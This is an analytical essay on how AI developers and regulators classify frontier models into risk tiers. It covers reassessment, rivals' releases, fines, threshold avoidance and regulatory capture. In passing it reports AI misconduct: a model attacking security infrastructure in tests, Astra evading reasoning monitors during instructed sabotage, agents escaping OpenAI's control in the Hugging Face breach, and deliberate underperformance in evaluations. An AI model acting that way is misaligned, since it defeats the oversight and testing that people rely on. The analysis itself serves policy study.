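The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had to work this out under pressure in August 2026, when it delayed parts of Astra's development to build stronger protections. On 18 August it promised to revise the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But it did not move the boundary for Astra, its first model to reach it, and classified the model under the 2025 wording. It is not known to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

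Google DeepMind mostly added to its framework. When it introduced the manipulation threshold, it told Axios it had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. The tracked levels it added in April 2026 cover harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI team member, welcomes these levels but objects that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, or who inside the company can block a release.

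By contrast, Google DeepMind has narrowed the conditions for reassessing a model. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) required another risk assessment if a new version of a model performed materially better. Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), another assessment is required only if staff also believe that the improvement could materially undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. Staff may run lighter tests to help them decide, but they still have to guess the result of a full assessment before ordering one.

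### What should reopen a classification?

Six kinds of event should make a classifier look again:

- Someone finds a better way to prompt the model or connects it to better tools.
- The developer or a customer trains it further.
- A serious incident involves the model or a similar one.
- Someone finds a new way around its safeguards.
- A new and skilled group of attackers appears.
- Other developers make the same capability widely available.

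New tools and further training change what a model can do, so they can also change which tier it belongs in. Google DeepMind's rule for reassessment applies to new versions of its models, so a new tool built by an outsider would not trigger it, but the company also monitors its models after release, which might reveal the added capability. Retesting every old model after every new tool would be expensive. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models trained with similar compute and data and retesting one representative of each group, provided research shows that the models in a group respond alike to new tools.

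Incidents can reveal more about a model's behaviour than about its abilities. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents had been running. In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's tiers depend on ability, so this result does not move Sol to a higher one, but it is a good reason to monitor Sol more closely.

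New weaknesses in a model's safeguards should likewise reopen the decision to release it, even if its tier stays the same. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. A developer that accepted a model's risk because it trusted its monitoring should reconsider if the monitoring turns out to be weaker than it thought.

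### Does a rival's release justify a lower tier?

All three companies take their rivals into account. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Under its framework, OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

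Google DeepMind considers other public models when it decides whether a release is acceptable. It reasons that its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It applies similar reasoning to protection against theft. The company makes this argument in versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework, but doesn't promise in either to be more protective than its rivals.

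Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, mostly use comparisons with competitors to require more caution. If Anthropic had a clear lead with a model that crossed its research threshold, it would delay development and release until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. If all its competitors with models past that threshold could make such a case, Anthropic would match their protections and delay its own models until it had done so. It can still cite rivals' models to justify going ahead, but if that argument is a major part of the justification, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

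The argument from rivals has some force for a single release, because an attacker who can already use one dangerous model gains little from a second. But two companies can each use the other's releases to justify weak filters. Suppose company A releases a model with weak filters, and company B weakens its own in response. When A considers strengthening its filters, it can point out that B's model now gives attackers the same help. Each decision adds little risk, but neither company has a reason to fix the problem. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this effect but does not remove it.

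Wide availability can be a reason to relax some of the duties, but not to remove a label that describes capability, because it doesn't change what a model can do. If attackers can get the same answer from several other models, a filter that blocks it mostly inconveniences defenders. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it showed that other public models could write the same exploit code as Fable. But OpenAI would still need to monitor Astra for unauthorised actions however many rivals caught up, because another company's release doesn't make Astra any less likely to break into a system.

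### A model found dangerous in March

Suppose a developer releases a model in January after training it with 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's and the American states' thresholds. The developer's tests put the model in a lower tier for cyberattack. In March, an outside researcher connects it to better tools, and it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

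For drugs, the equivalent would be a medicine that officials put in Schedule IV in January, before learning in March that many people abuse it. For chemicals, it would be a solvent that a supplier labels as merely harmful before a new study links it to cancer.

| System | Who may start | Who must prove what | Time limit | Route back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | The company | The company can act once it cannot rule the ability out | None; Astra's label came 25 days after the first public warning | The company decides |
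| EU AI Act | The Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel | The Commission must show capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the high tier | None for designation | The developer can ask for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |
| US Executive Order 14409 | The developer can approach the government | The NSA applies a classified threshold | None for a model already on sale | None stated |
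| US drug scheduling | The DEA, the health secretary or any interested party | The DEA must make the legal findings, using the health department's evaluation | None fixed | A new rule, by the same procedure |
| EU chemical classification | The supplier, or an authority seeking a binding entry | The supplier weighs the evidence itself; an authority must persuade ECHA's scientists | No fixed number of months yet for the supplier's label; about five years for a binding entry if everyone uses the full time | The supplier can revise its own label; a binding entry needs a new proposal or a court ruling |

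The company could act fastest, as OpenAI did with Astra. But OpenAI had not yet released Astra, whereas customers have been using the January model for two months, so OpenAI would have to add safeguards quickly or withdraw the model under its own framework.

The outcome would also depend on which company made the model. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the discovery would not change the model's tier, though the company could still strengthen its filters. Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold and aims to tell the authorities if a model above a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

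In the EU, the January classification determines who has to prove the case in March. Because the model is below 10^25 operations, the Commission has to discover the problem and make the case for designation. If the developer had used more than that, the model would already be in the high tier and the developer would have to argue for removing it. A model that gets its ability from efficient training or better tools therefore stays in the lower tier longer than an equally dangerous one that took more computing power.

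The executive order would help least, because its voluntary review happens before release. The Commerce Department could restrict the model within days, as it did with Fable 5, but that would bypass the order's classification system.

The drug and chemical procedures produce a better record of the reasons for a decision, but an AI model could be obsolete before they finished. Hydrocodone tablets took 15 years to move up one schedule. The DEA has a faster emergency procedure, with 30 days' notice, for drugs that are not yet controlled, and a similar one would suit the March discovery better than the ordinary procedure.

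### Why models seldom move down

Neither Anthropic's policy nor Google DeepMind's framework sets out how a named model would return to a lower tier. One reason is that a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, so it takes several failures to justify a move down.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that each test would reveal the ability 70% of the time if the model had it. If the model fails one test, the chance falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or about 23%. After three failures it is about 2.6%, and after four about 0.8%. If a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary restriction, the higher tier is the better choice until the chance falls below about 2%, so the model must fail four tests to justify the lower tier. A single success would keep it in the higher tier. In practice, four failures may not be enough, because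 tests by the same team share blind spots.

Developers also have little reason to gather this evidence, because they would probably be selling a newer model by the time they had it.

Moving the boundary between tiers is easier than moving a model across it. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating an early level of autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that models at that level did not need them. Such a change is reasonable if the company overestimated a danger and explains why it changed its mind. But it lowers the requirements for every future model at that level, including ones nobody has tested.

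### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A classification with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. If high-tier labels expired after six months, regulators would have to keep justifying the restrictions, and fewer models would stay in the tier through neglect. But a dangerous model could also leave the tier because the staff had a backlog. Congress kept extending the fentanyl order because of this problem.

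It may be more useful to put an expiry date on lower-tier classifications. The developer would have to retest the model by a fixed date or treat it as high-tier. This would catch gradual improvements in tools that no single incident had revealed. In the example above, a two-month limit would have forced a retest in March, but a six-month limit would not have forced one until July. The developer would therefore still need to review the classification when new evidence arrived.

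Frequent reviews can also make testing worse. Anthropic used to reassess its models every three months, but extended the interval to six in October 2024 because teams were putting frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. Anthropic reported on its policy page that one round had been three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company that had to assess 12 public models every six months would run about one assessment every two weeks, unless it could test similar models as a group.

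Anthropic's regular risk reports now serve partly as scheduled reviews. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year. That review could correct an outdated threshold but might not detect a change in an individual model.

### When the weights are already public

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add filters for every customer at once, or switch the model off. If it has released the weights, people can keep using the copies they have downloaded and remove the safeguards. Moving the model to a higher tier later can't undo this, so a mistake made before release lasts much longer.

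Suppose a developer takes two months to find a mistake in a hosted model and another month to fix it, so attackers have three months to exploit it. If the weights were public, attackers might have 36 months before society's defences catch up. If harm is proportional to time, the mistake does 12 times as much damage. If missing a danger was 50 times as bad as restricting the hosted model unnecessarily, it is 600 times as bad with public weights. The higher tier is then the better choice once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 601, or about 0.17%, compared with about 2% for the hosted model. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer should want much stronger evidence of safety before releasing weights than before offering the same model through its own service.

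Google DeepMind allows open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. That can be reasonable, since researchers and defenders also benefit from open models, but the company cannot reverse a release when it learns more.

Moving a model to a higher tier after its weights are released can still stop the developer from publishing the weights of the next version, require companies that host the model to monitor its use, and prompt defenders to fix the flaws the model can exploit. It cannot restrict copies on private machines, and while those copies circulate, other developers can cite them as a reason to relax their own safeguards.

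## When do developers gain from a smaller or a larger high tier?

A developer that classifies its own model has a financial stake in the result. It has a reason to leave the model out of the high tier if the tier's costs exceed the revenue it brings in, and to exaggerate the model's danger if the revenue is greater.

### When the lower label pays

Suppose a model belongs in the high tier and its developer cares only about money. The developer gains from choosing the low label if:

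cost of the high label − its benefits > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the high label would cost a developer $50 million and bring in $10 million, so avoiding it with a false label saves $40 million. If the authorities have a 50% chance of detecting the false label, the penalty must exceed $80 million to make honest labeling cheaper. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed $400 million.

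Delay alone could cost that much. If a new model would add $100 million a month to a company's revenue, the company loses about $50 million by releasing it two weeks late. The company also has to pay for security, such as the computing power OpenAI used to monitor Astra, and it can lose customers if strict filters block their legitimate work.

It is less clear whether liability gives developers a reason to want a smaller or a larger high tier. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight. A high label is a written record of such knowledge, so a cautious lawyer might prefer not to have one. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and a low label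 on a dangerous model would support such a claim.

The rule describes a company's financial incentives but doesn't predict what the company will do. OpenAI put Astra in its Critical tier and slowed its own work, although no law required the label. Its staff may have cared about the danger itself, and a disaster would also have hurt the company.

### What the fines can deter

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that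 were reasonable and made in good faith.

The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies if the developer gives the Commission misleading information or refuses access to a model for testing.

The table applies these limits to the developer that saves $40 million by choosing the low label. For simplicity, it treats a euro as worth a dollar.

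| Law and developer | Maximum fine | Chance of detection above which the fine deters |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Not even certain detection is enough |
| California before the cut, one violation | $10 million | Not even certain detection is enough |
| EU, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | Not even certain detection is enough |
| EU, turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | 67% |
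| EU, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 7% |

In California, a developer with $40 million at stake and a 50% chance of being caught would be deterred only if it expected penalties for more than 80 separate violations. The EU's fine is a serious threat to a large company with that much at stake, but a weak one to a start-up.

These are maximum fines, and the Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate. It has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the code of practice. If it fined the largest company in the table €60 million, a tenth of the maximum, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 7% to 67%.

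Losing the European market could cost a developer far more than the high label. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer that earns $100 million a month from a model in Europe would lose more from one month off the market than the high label would have cost. The Commission is not known to have used this power yet, so developers can only guess how readily it would.

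### Who would notice a wrong label?

To punish a developer, someone has to check the label and then prove it wrong. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, the chance of punishment is 25%, and the penalty in the example has to exceed $160 million to deter mislabeling.

The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The EU has also asked outsiders for help. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, in addition to the one for whistleblowers.

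The Hugging Face attack shows how much officials still depend on the companies for information. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, according to California's complaint. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. A model placed in the wrong tier is much harder to spot than a break-in if it has not yet hurt anyone.

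Officials scrutinize developers more closely once there is a victim. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By mid-November the state had sued the company, which it accuses of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

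The state's complaint cites California laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so a developer there cannot treat SB 53's $1 million penalty as the most it could lose. But the allegations are unproven and concern how OpenAI ran its tests, so the case is weak evidence that California would detect a model in the wrong tier before the model did any damage.

### Staying just below the line

A developer can also avoid the high tier lawfully by training a model with slightly less compute. This is mainly attractive to developers who are already close to the threshold. A developer that plans to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations can drop below the American states' threshold by cutting about 5%, which would hardly affect the model's ability, while one that plans to use 3 × 10^26 would have to cut two-thirds.

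Economists have studied this behaviour in France, where companies with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found a large cluster of companies just below the threshold and a sharp drop at 50 employees.

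In their model, better managers run larger companies. A manager whose company would ideally have slightly more than 49 workers stays at 49, because the profit from a few more workers would not cover the cost of the new duties. A manager who could profitably run a much larger company accepts the duties and grows. They used the cluster, the gap after it and the shortage of larger companies to estimate that the duties cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

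But the tax records contained the number of employees each company declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from payroll records, where mistakes can bring heavy fines, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that declared too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and companies with 51 to leave out two.

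Companies faced no tax penalty for putting the wrong number of employees on the tax form, and many apparently avoided the duties this way without changing the size of the business. Only about 25% of companies that declared just under 50 employees had an active works council or were trying to elect one, compared with about 60% of those that declared just over 50.

Garicano and colleagues had also looked at payroll data and found a smaller jump there. They argue that their estimate still holds because it depends more on the shortage of companies well above 50 employees than on the spike. The two teams disagree about how many companies really stayed small, but both find that declared employee numbers cluster below the threshold.

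The under-reporting is the more useful warning for AI. A Californian developer counts its own computing operations, and no agency routinely checks the total, much as nobody checked the tax form. The equivalent of payroll data would be records that other people also rely on, such as bills for chips, cloud computing and electricity.

Clustering would be much harder to detect among AI developers. The French study's main sample had about 200,000 manufacturing companies, whereas only a handful of developers train models near 10^26 operations. Outsiders also have only rough estimates of compute. In a simulation by Garicano and colleagues, a spike remained visible as a bulge when measurements were typically off by about 16%, but almost vanished when they were off by about 65%. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 is no evidence of avoidance, because more efficient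 methods would have the same result and the disclosure doesn't show whether any model stopped just short of the line.

Avoidance can also do less harm in AI than in France, where a company that stays small to escape the rules produces less and employs fewer people. A developer that trains a weaker model to avoid the high tier reduces the danger the tier is meant to control. The public loses only if the developer keeps the ability while lowering the count, for instance through distillation.

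### A dispute over how to count

Even an honest count can be disputed. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In April 2023, the Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando as one based on a count of more than 83 million users, while Zalando put the figure at about 30 million.

The companies that sell through Zalando's site caused the difference. The Act covered the site only where it carried other sellers' products, so Zalando estimated the number of relevant users from the value of those sellers' sales. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected this method, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). Anyone who saw the other sellers' information counted as a user, whether or not they bought anything. Zalando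 could not separate visitors who had seen this information from those who had not, so the Commission could count them all.

Courthouse News reports that the judges also accepted some vagueness in the definition of a user, because the definition has to work for many kinds of platform. Zalando has appealed on six grounds, including that the court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). No ruling on the appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

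If the same reasoning applied to the AI Act, and a developer trained several models on shared chips but kept poor records, the Commission could attribute all the compute to one model. That would give developers a reason to keep good records even when a vague total might suit them better. But the AI Act is a different law, and the appeal could still overturn the reasoning. Zalando also argued openly for its method of counting, so the case doesn't show how often companies hide their numbers. And the Commission could fall back on a total of 83 million visitors, but no such total exists for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

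### Reading results narrowly

Capability thresholds leave more room for interpretation. Suppose a company's high tier covers models that can complete a five-stage cyberattack without human help. A model finishes four stages alone and needs one short hint for the fifth. A company that wants to keep the model out of the high tier can say it needed help. An evaluator with nothing at stake might reply that any attacker could have supplied the hint.

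A developer that wants its model in or out of the high tier doesn't have to lie, because it can choose which result to emphasize. Anthropic stressed the weaknesses of Mythos 5.2, but a company that wanted the high label could have stressed the time the model saved its expert users. A developer could also deliberately let a model underperform in tests.

Even a regulator that sees all the evidence may be unable to show that such a reading breaks the law, and SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If a regulator is certain to check but has only a 5% chance of proving the label wrong, the penalty in the example has to exceed $800 million. Raising the fine that far is impractical. Setting a pass mark before testing would help more, because it leaves less room for a narrow reading.

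### Why a company might want the high label

In the first example, the high label brought in $10 million. If it brought in $70 million, the developer would want it whether or not the model belonged in the high tier. Overstating a model's danger is also fairly safe, since neither SB 53 nor the AI Act fines a company for safeguards the model didn't need.

The most obvious benefit to a developer of having a model in the high tier is publicity. Describing a model as too dangerous to release suggests that it is very capable, and investors and customers pay for capability. The developer may also gain access to officials who want to understand the danger or use the model themselves.

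A wider tier can also hurt a developer's rivals. Suppose being in the tier costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $200 million. The larger company could gain more from its rivals' burden than it spends on its own compliance, which gives it a reason to lobby for broad definitions. This tactic would work poorly under SB 53, because the law's revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from the strictest duties. The EU's compute threshold has no such exemption.

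### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it to a group of technology companies in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's policy had no tier for cyber capabilities, so the company restricted the model without formally rating it as high in that area.

Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for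 a model it was not selling, and announced no plans for a commercial release.

Others suspected a marketing motive. Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, called such announcements catnip for the technology press. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the "purposely vague language" and asked whether Anthropic was trying to attract investment without scrutiny, according to *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*. The Guardian described the decision as both competitive positioning and a safety measure, without accusing the company of insincerity, according to a Claw Times summary.

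One commenter on Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) suggested checking whether the model had really found so many critical flaws by looking for a surge in patches, and saw no surge ten days after the announcement. That was too soon to settle much, since companies can take months to fix a flaw and often don't disclose it until it's fixed.

Later events make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger. Allied governments used Mythos on their critical systems, and OpenAI, which had no reason to support a competitor's claims, found comparable abilities in Astra. The best contrary evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which argued in June that even its small Haiku model could write the exploit code that had alarmed officials. But that argument concerned one piece of code and doesn't show that Haiku could have found thousands of flaws.

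The evidence about motives is more mixed. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong cyber filters. It may have needed the time to build safeguards, or it may have wanted to build demand before the launch. In November, long after the publicity had faded, Anthropic still required organisations to apply for the less filtered Mythos. That fits the safety explanation better, although restricting a product to selected customers can also make commercial sense.

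Anthropic got attention in Washington, whatever it intended. Agile Brand Guide's *Anthropic Mythos controversy* lists an Associated Press report of 18 April that the White House chief of staff had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the new technology. Such a meeting was probably very useful to the company because it was in dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic could have avoided much of the suspicion by letting a government laboratory or another outside tester announce the findings. The public would have received the same warning from someone with less to gain, and Anthropic would have received less credit.

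### Did the June order teach companies to keep quiet?

Eight weeks after that meeting was reported, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Some critics thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. Two days before the order, Amodei had called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat from frontier models and asked for mandatory third-party testing, according to Just Security. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but also criticised the government's action.

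If they are right, other developers have reason to say less about what their models can do, because a frank account might lead officials to withdraw a model. Publicity about danger would then hurt developers instead of helping them.

Whether publishing test results helps a developer depends on what officials are trying to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between restricting any model with a sensitive ability and restricting only models that add to what attackers can already get elsewhere. Under the first approach, every published finding about a dangerous ability can count against the developer. Under the second, a developer benefits from publishing comparisons with its rivals, as Anthropic did when it tested other models on the disputed code. Hoefer points out that the government has published no standard linking test results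 to restrictions, so a developer cannot predict what restrictions a disclosure might bring.

The facts of the case fit the argument less well. Officials acted on another company's demonstration, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns with the White House, according to Just Security. Anthropic's own publications may have made officials more nervous, but they did not reveal the jailbreak. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should choose more carefully which partners test its models, which would also reduce outside scrutiny of its labels.

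Companies also kept disclosing bad news after June. OpenAI published its Critical label for Astra, and Anthropic raised its published rating of misalignment risk and let METR publish a critical review. If the order had made both companies afraid to disclose bad news, they would probably have withheld at least some of this.

This evidence is limited because outsiders can't see what a company decided not to publish, and some of the disclosures may have had other causes. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have kept the Hugging Face attack secret once its victim knew. Researchers could compare the detail and timing of system cards before and after June, or ask outside testers whether their access has changed, but no such study seems to have appeared. For now, a large fall in public disclosure by the two companies looks unlikely, but a less visible change in what they share with partners and officials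 remains possible.

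## Who might capture the classifier?

A developer that can't classify its own models still has a reason to influence whoever does, because the label determines which obligations it faces. Capture happens when a classifier's decisions come to serve a particular interest instead of the rule's public purpose. That interest is often a company's, but it can also be a president's or the classifying agency's own.

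Capture can happen in four main ways. Companies can lobby over the definition of the high tier. A classifier can come to depend on the industry for its data and staff. People in government can use the label to help allies or hurt opponents. And an auditor may go easy on a company that pays it.

### Stigler's theory and a criticism

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies that each stand to gain millions are more likely to organise than millions of customers who each lose a few dollars. An organised industry can then supply the votes and money that politicians need.

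In one test, Stigler examined a threshold, the weight limit that each American state set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They also tended to be higher where the roads were better, so lobbying was not the whole explanation.

Critics object that the theory makes capture too easy to find. A rule can help both an industry and the public, and an industry may like a decision it did nothing to cause. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that the decision moved away from it, and that the industry caused the move. The theory also did not easily explain why Congress deregulated airlines and trucking between 1978 and 1980 over the objections of many of the companies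 that regulation had protected.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues draw on Carpenter's work and use "capture" only for policies that go against the public interest and result from industry influence. Successful lobbying for a good rule is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence. Stigler was mainly concerned with established companies that want strict rules to keep out newcomers, but Wei and colleagues also include companies that lobby for weak rules.

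### What the experts feared

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

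Experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, and information management, such as withholding facts about a model, in nine.

Most of the experts worried about the industry's influence but did not think it had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea of regulatory barriers to entry made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. A European expert described attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

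These counts show what experts considered important, not how often companies used each method or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and it left out the companies' own account of their motives. The interviews also took place before any of the four AI laws now in force took effect, and companies may behave differently once a label costs them money.

Other evidence supports the view that AI companies mostly want a smaller tier. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. It also lists groups that might try to sway a central AI regulator because AI threatens their income, including universities, lawyers, health companies and the media. These groups would have a reason to want a wide tier with heavy duties, so a regulator that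 developers had not captured could still over-classify models to please them.

### Google's case against the EU's tiers

In October 2023, EU negotiators were considering one extra tier for "very capable foundation models" and another for widely used general-purpose systems, which they called systems "at scale". In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google asked them to drop the "at scale" tier and rejected compute, training data and user numbers as measures of risk.

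Google pointed out that better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and that smaller models can imitate larger ones. It also argued that a model with few users could do great harm if those users made decisions in critical sectors. It preferred to test what models can do, and compared this to crash-testing cars rather than inspecting how the factory built them.

Much of this has held up well, as Anthropic's 2026 models show. But Google wanted to leave the tests and thresholds to voluntary codes or similar forums, though it admitted that benchmarks were still at a very early stage. Developers would then have helped set the thresholds for their own models. Google also wanted the tests to take account of safeguards, which could let a developer leave the tier by adding filters, and it opposed a general duty to let outsiders test models.

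Google had an obvious stake, since few companies have as many users, which is a reason to check its arguments rather than dismiss them. The final Act has no separate "at scale" tier, but it keeps a compute threshold, lets the Commission consider user numbers, and leaves the Commission to decide whether to change that threshold. Google therefore lost on who decides. Its paper also cannot show why the tier disappeared, because France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for such models too. By Carpenter's standard, this is evidence of lobbying with mixed success, not of capture.

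### Who saw the American framework?

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Trump administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations about the unpublished framework. Twenty-eight organisations from the left and right asked the president on 9 September to publish it. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

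A company that has read the rules can plan its launch around a 30-day review instead of guessing. But several facts weaken the charge of capture. Some smaller companies attended the August briefing. The largest developers had not seen the finished framework by that morning, so they probably didn't write it, though officials may have consulted them earlier. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most of the open-model developers who missed the briefing therefore had no review to prepare for.

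The exemption could help or hurt developers of open models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it might help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles. But customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exemption also may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, which would subject their developers to rules that others had discussed without them.

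Briefing only some companies is defensible, because officials have to discuss security with the companies whose models they will examine, and even the coalition accepts that some parts may need to stay secret. The companies did nothing improper by accepting an invitation. The unequal access is well documented, but no published evidence shows that the companies used it to move the threshold in their favour.

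### Judging with the industry's evidence

Regulators often need help from the companies they regulate. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel explains that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private companies pay more. Staff borrowed from industry bring expertise but may expect to return there. University experts are not fully independent either. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies.

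The EU's dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows how expert bodies can disagree when the data also come from industry. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The European Chemicals Agency's Risk Assessment Committee concluded in 2017, and again in 2022, that the evidence did not justify any cancer classification. IARC used only publicly available evidence, while the EU's experts also had unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for.

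Critics then looked at how German authorities had prepared the EU's assessment. In 2019, Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher, working for a group of members of the European Parliament, found that officials had copied about half the text of the chapters on published health studies from the manufacturers' application. The copied text included the companies' opinions of which independent studies were reliable. The German institute replied that assessors normally reuse an applicant's text once they have checked it and agree with it.

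Copying is a good reason to distrust the process, but it doesn't prove that the conclusion was wrong. In 2018, a publicly funded American study of more than 54,000 people who applied pesticides found no significant link between glyphosate and cancer overall. The other side had financial interests too. Christopher Portier, a scientist who advised the IARC panel, soon afterwards became a paid consultant to law firms whose clients were suing over glyphosate.

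The most useful result of the dispute was a change in disclosure rules. In March 2019, the EU's General Court ordered the European Food Safety Authority to release more of the manufacturers' cancer studies. Since 2021, EU law has also required companies to tell the authority when they commission safety studies, so that they can't quietly drop one with a bad result. AI developers could likewise register each dangerous-capability test before running it. An official would then know that a developer had run ten tests, even if its report discussed only the three with reassuring results.

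### Could a government use the label against a company?

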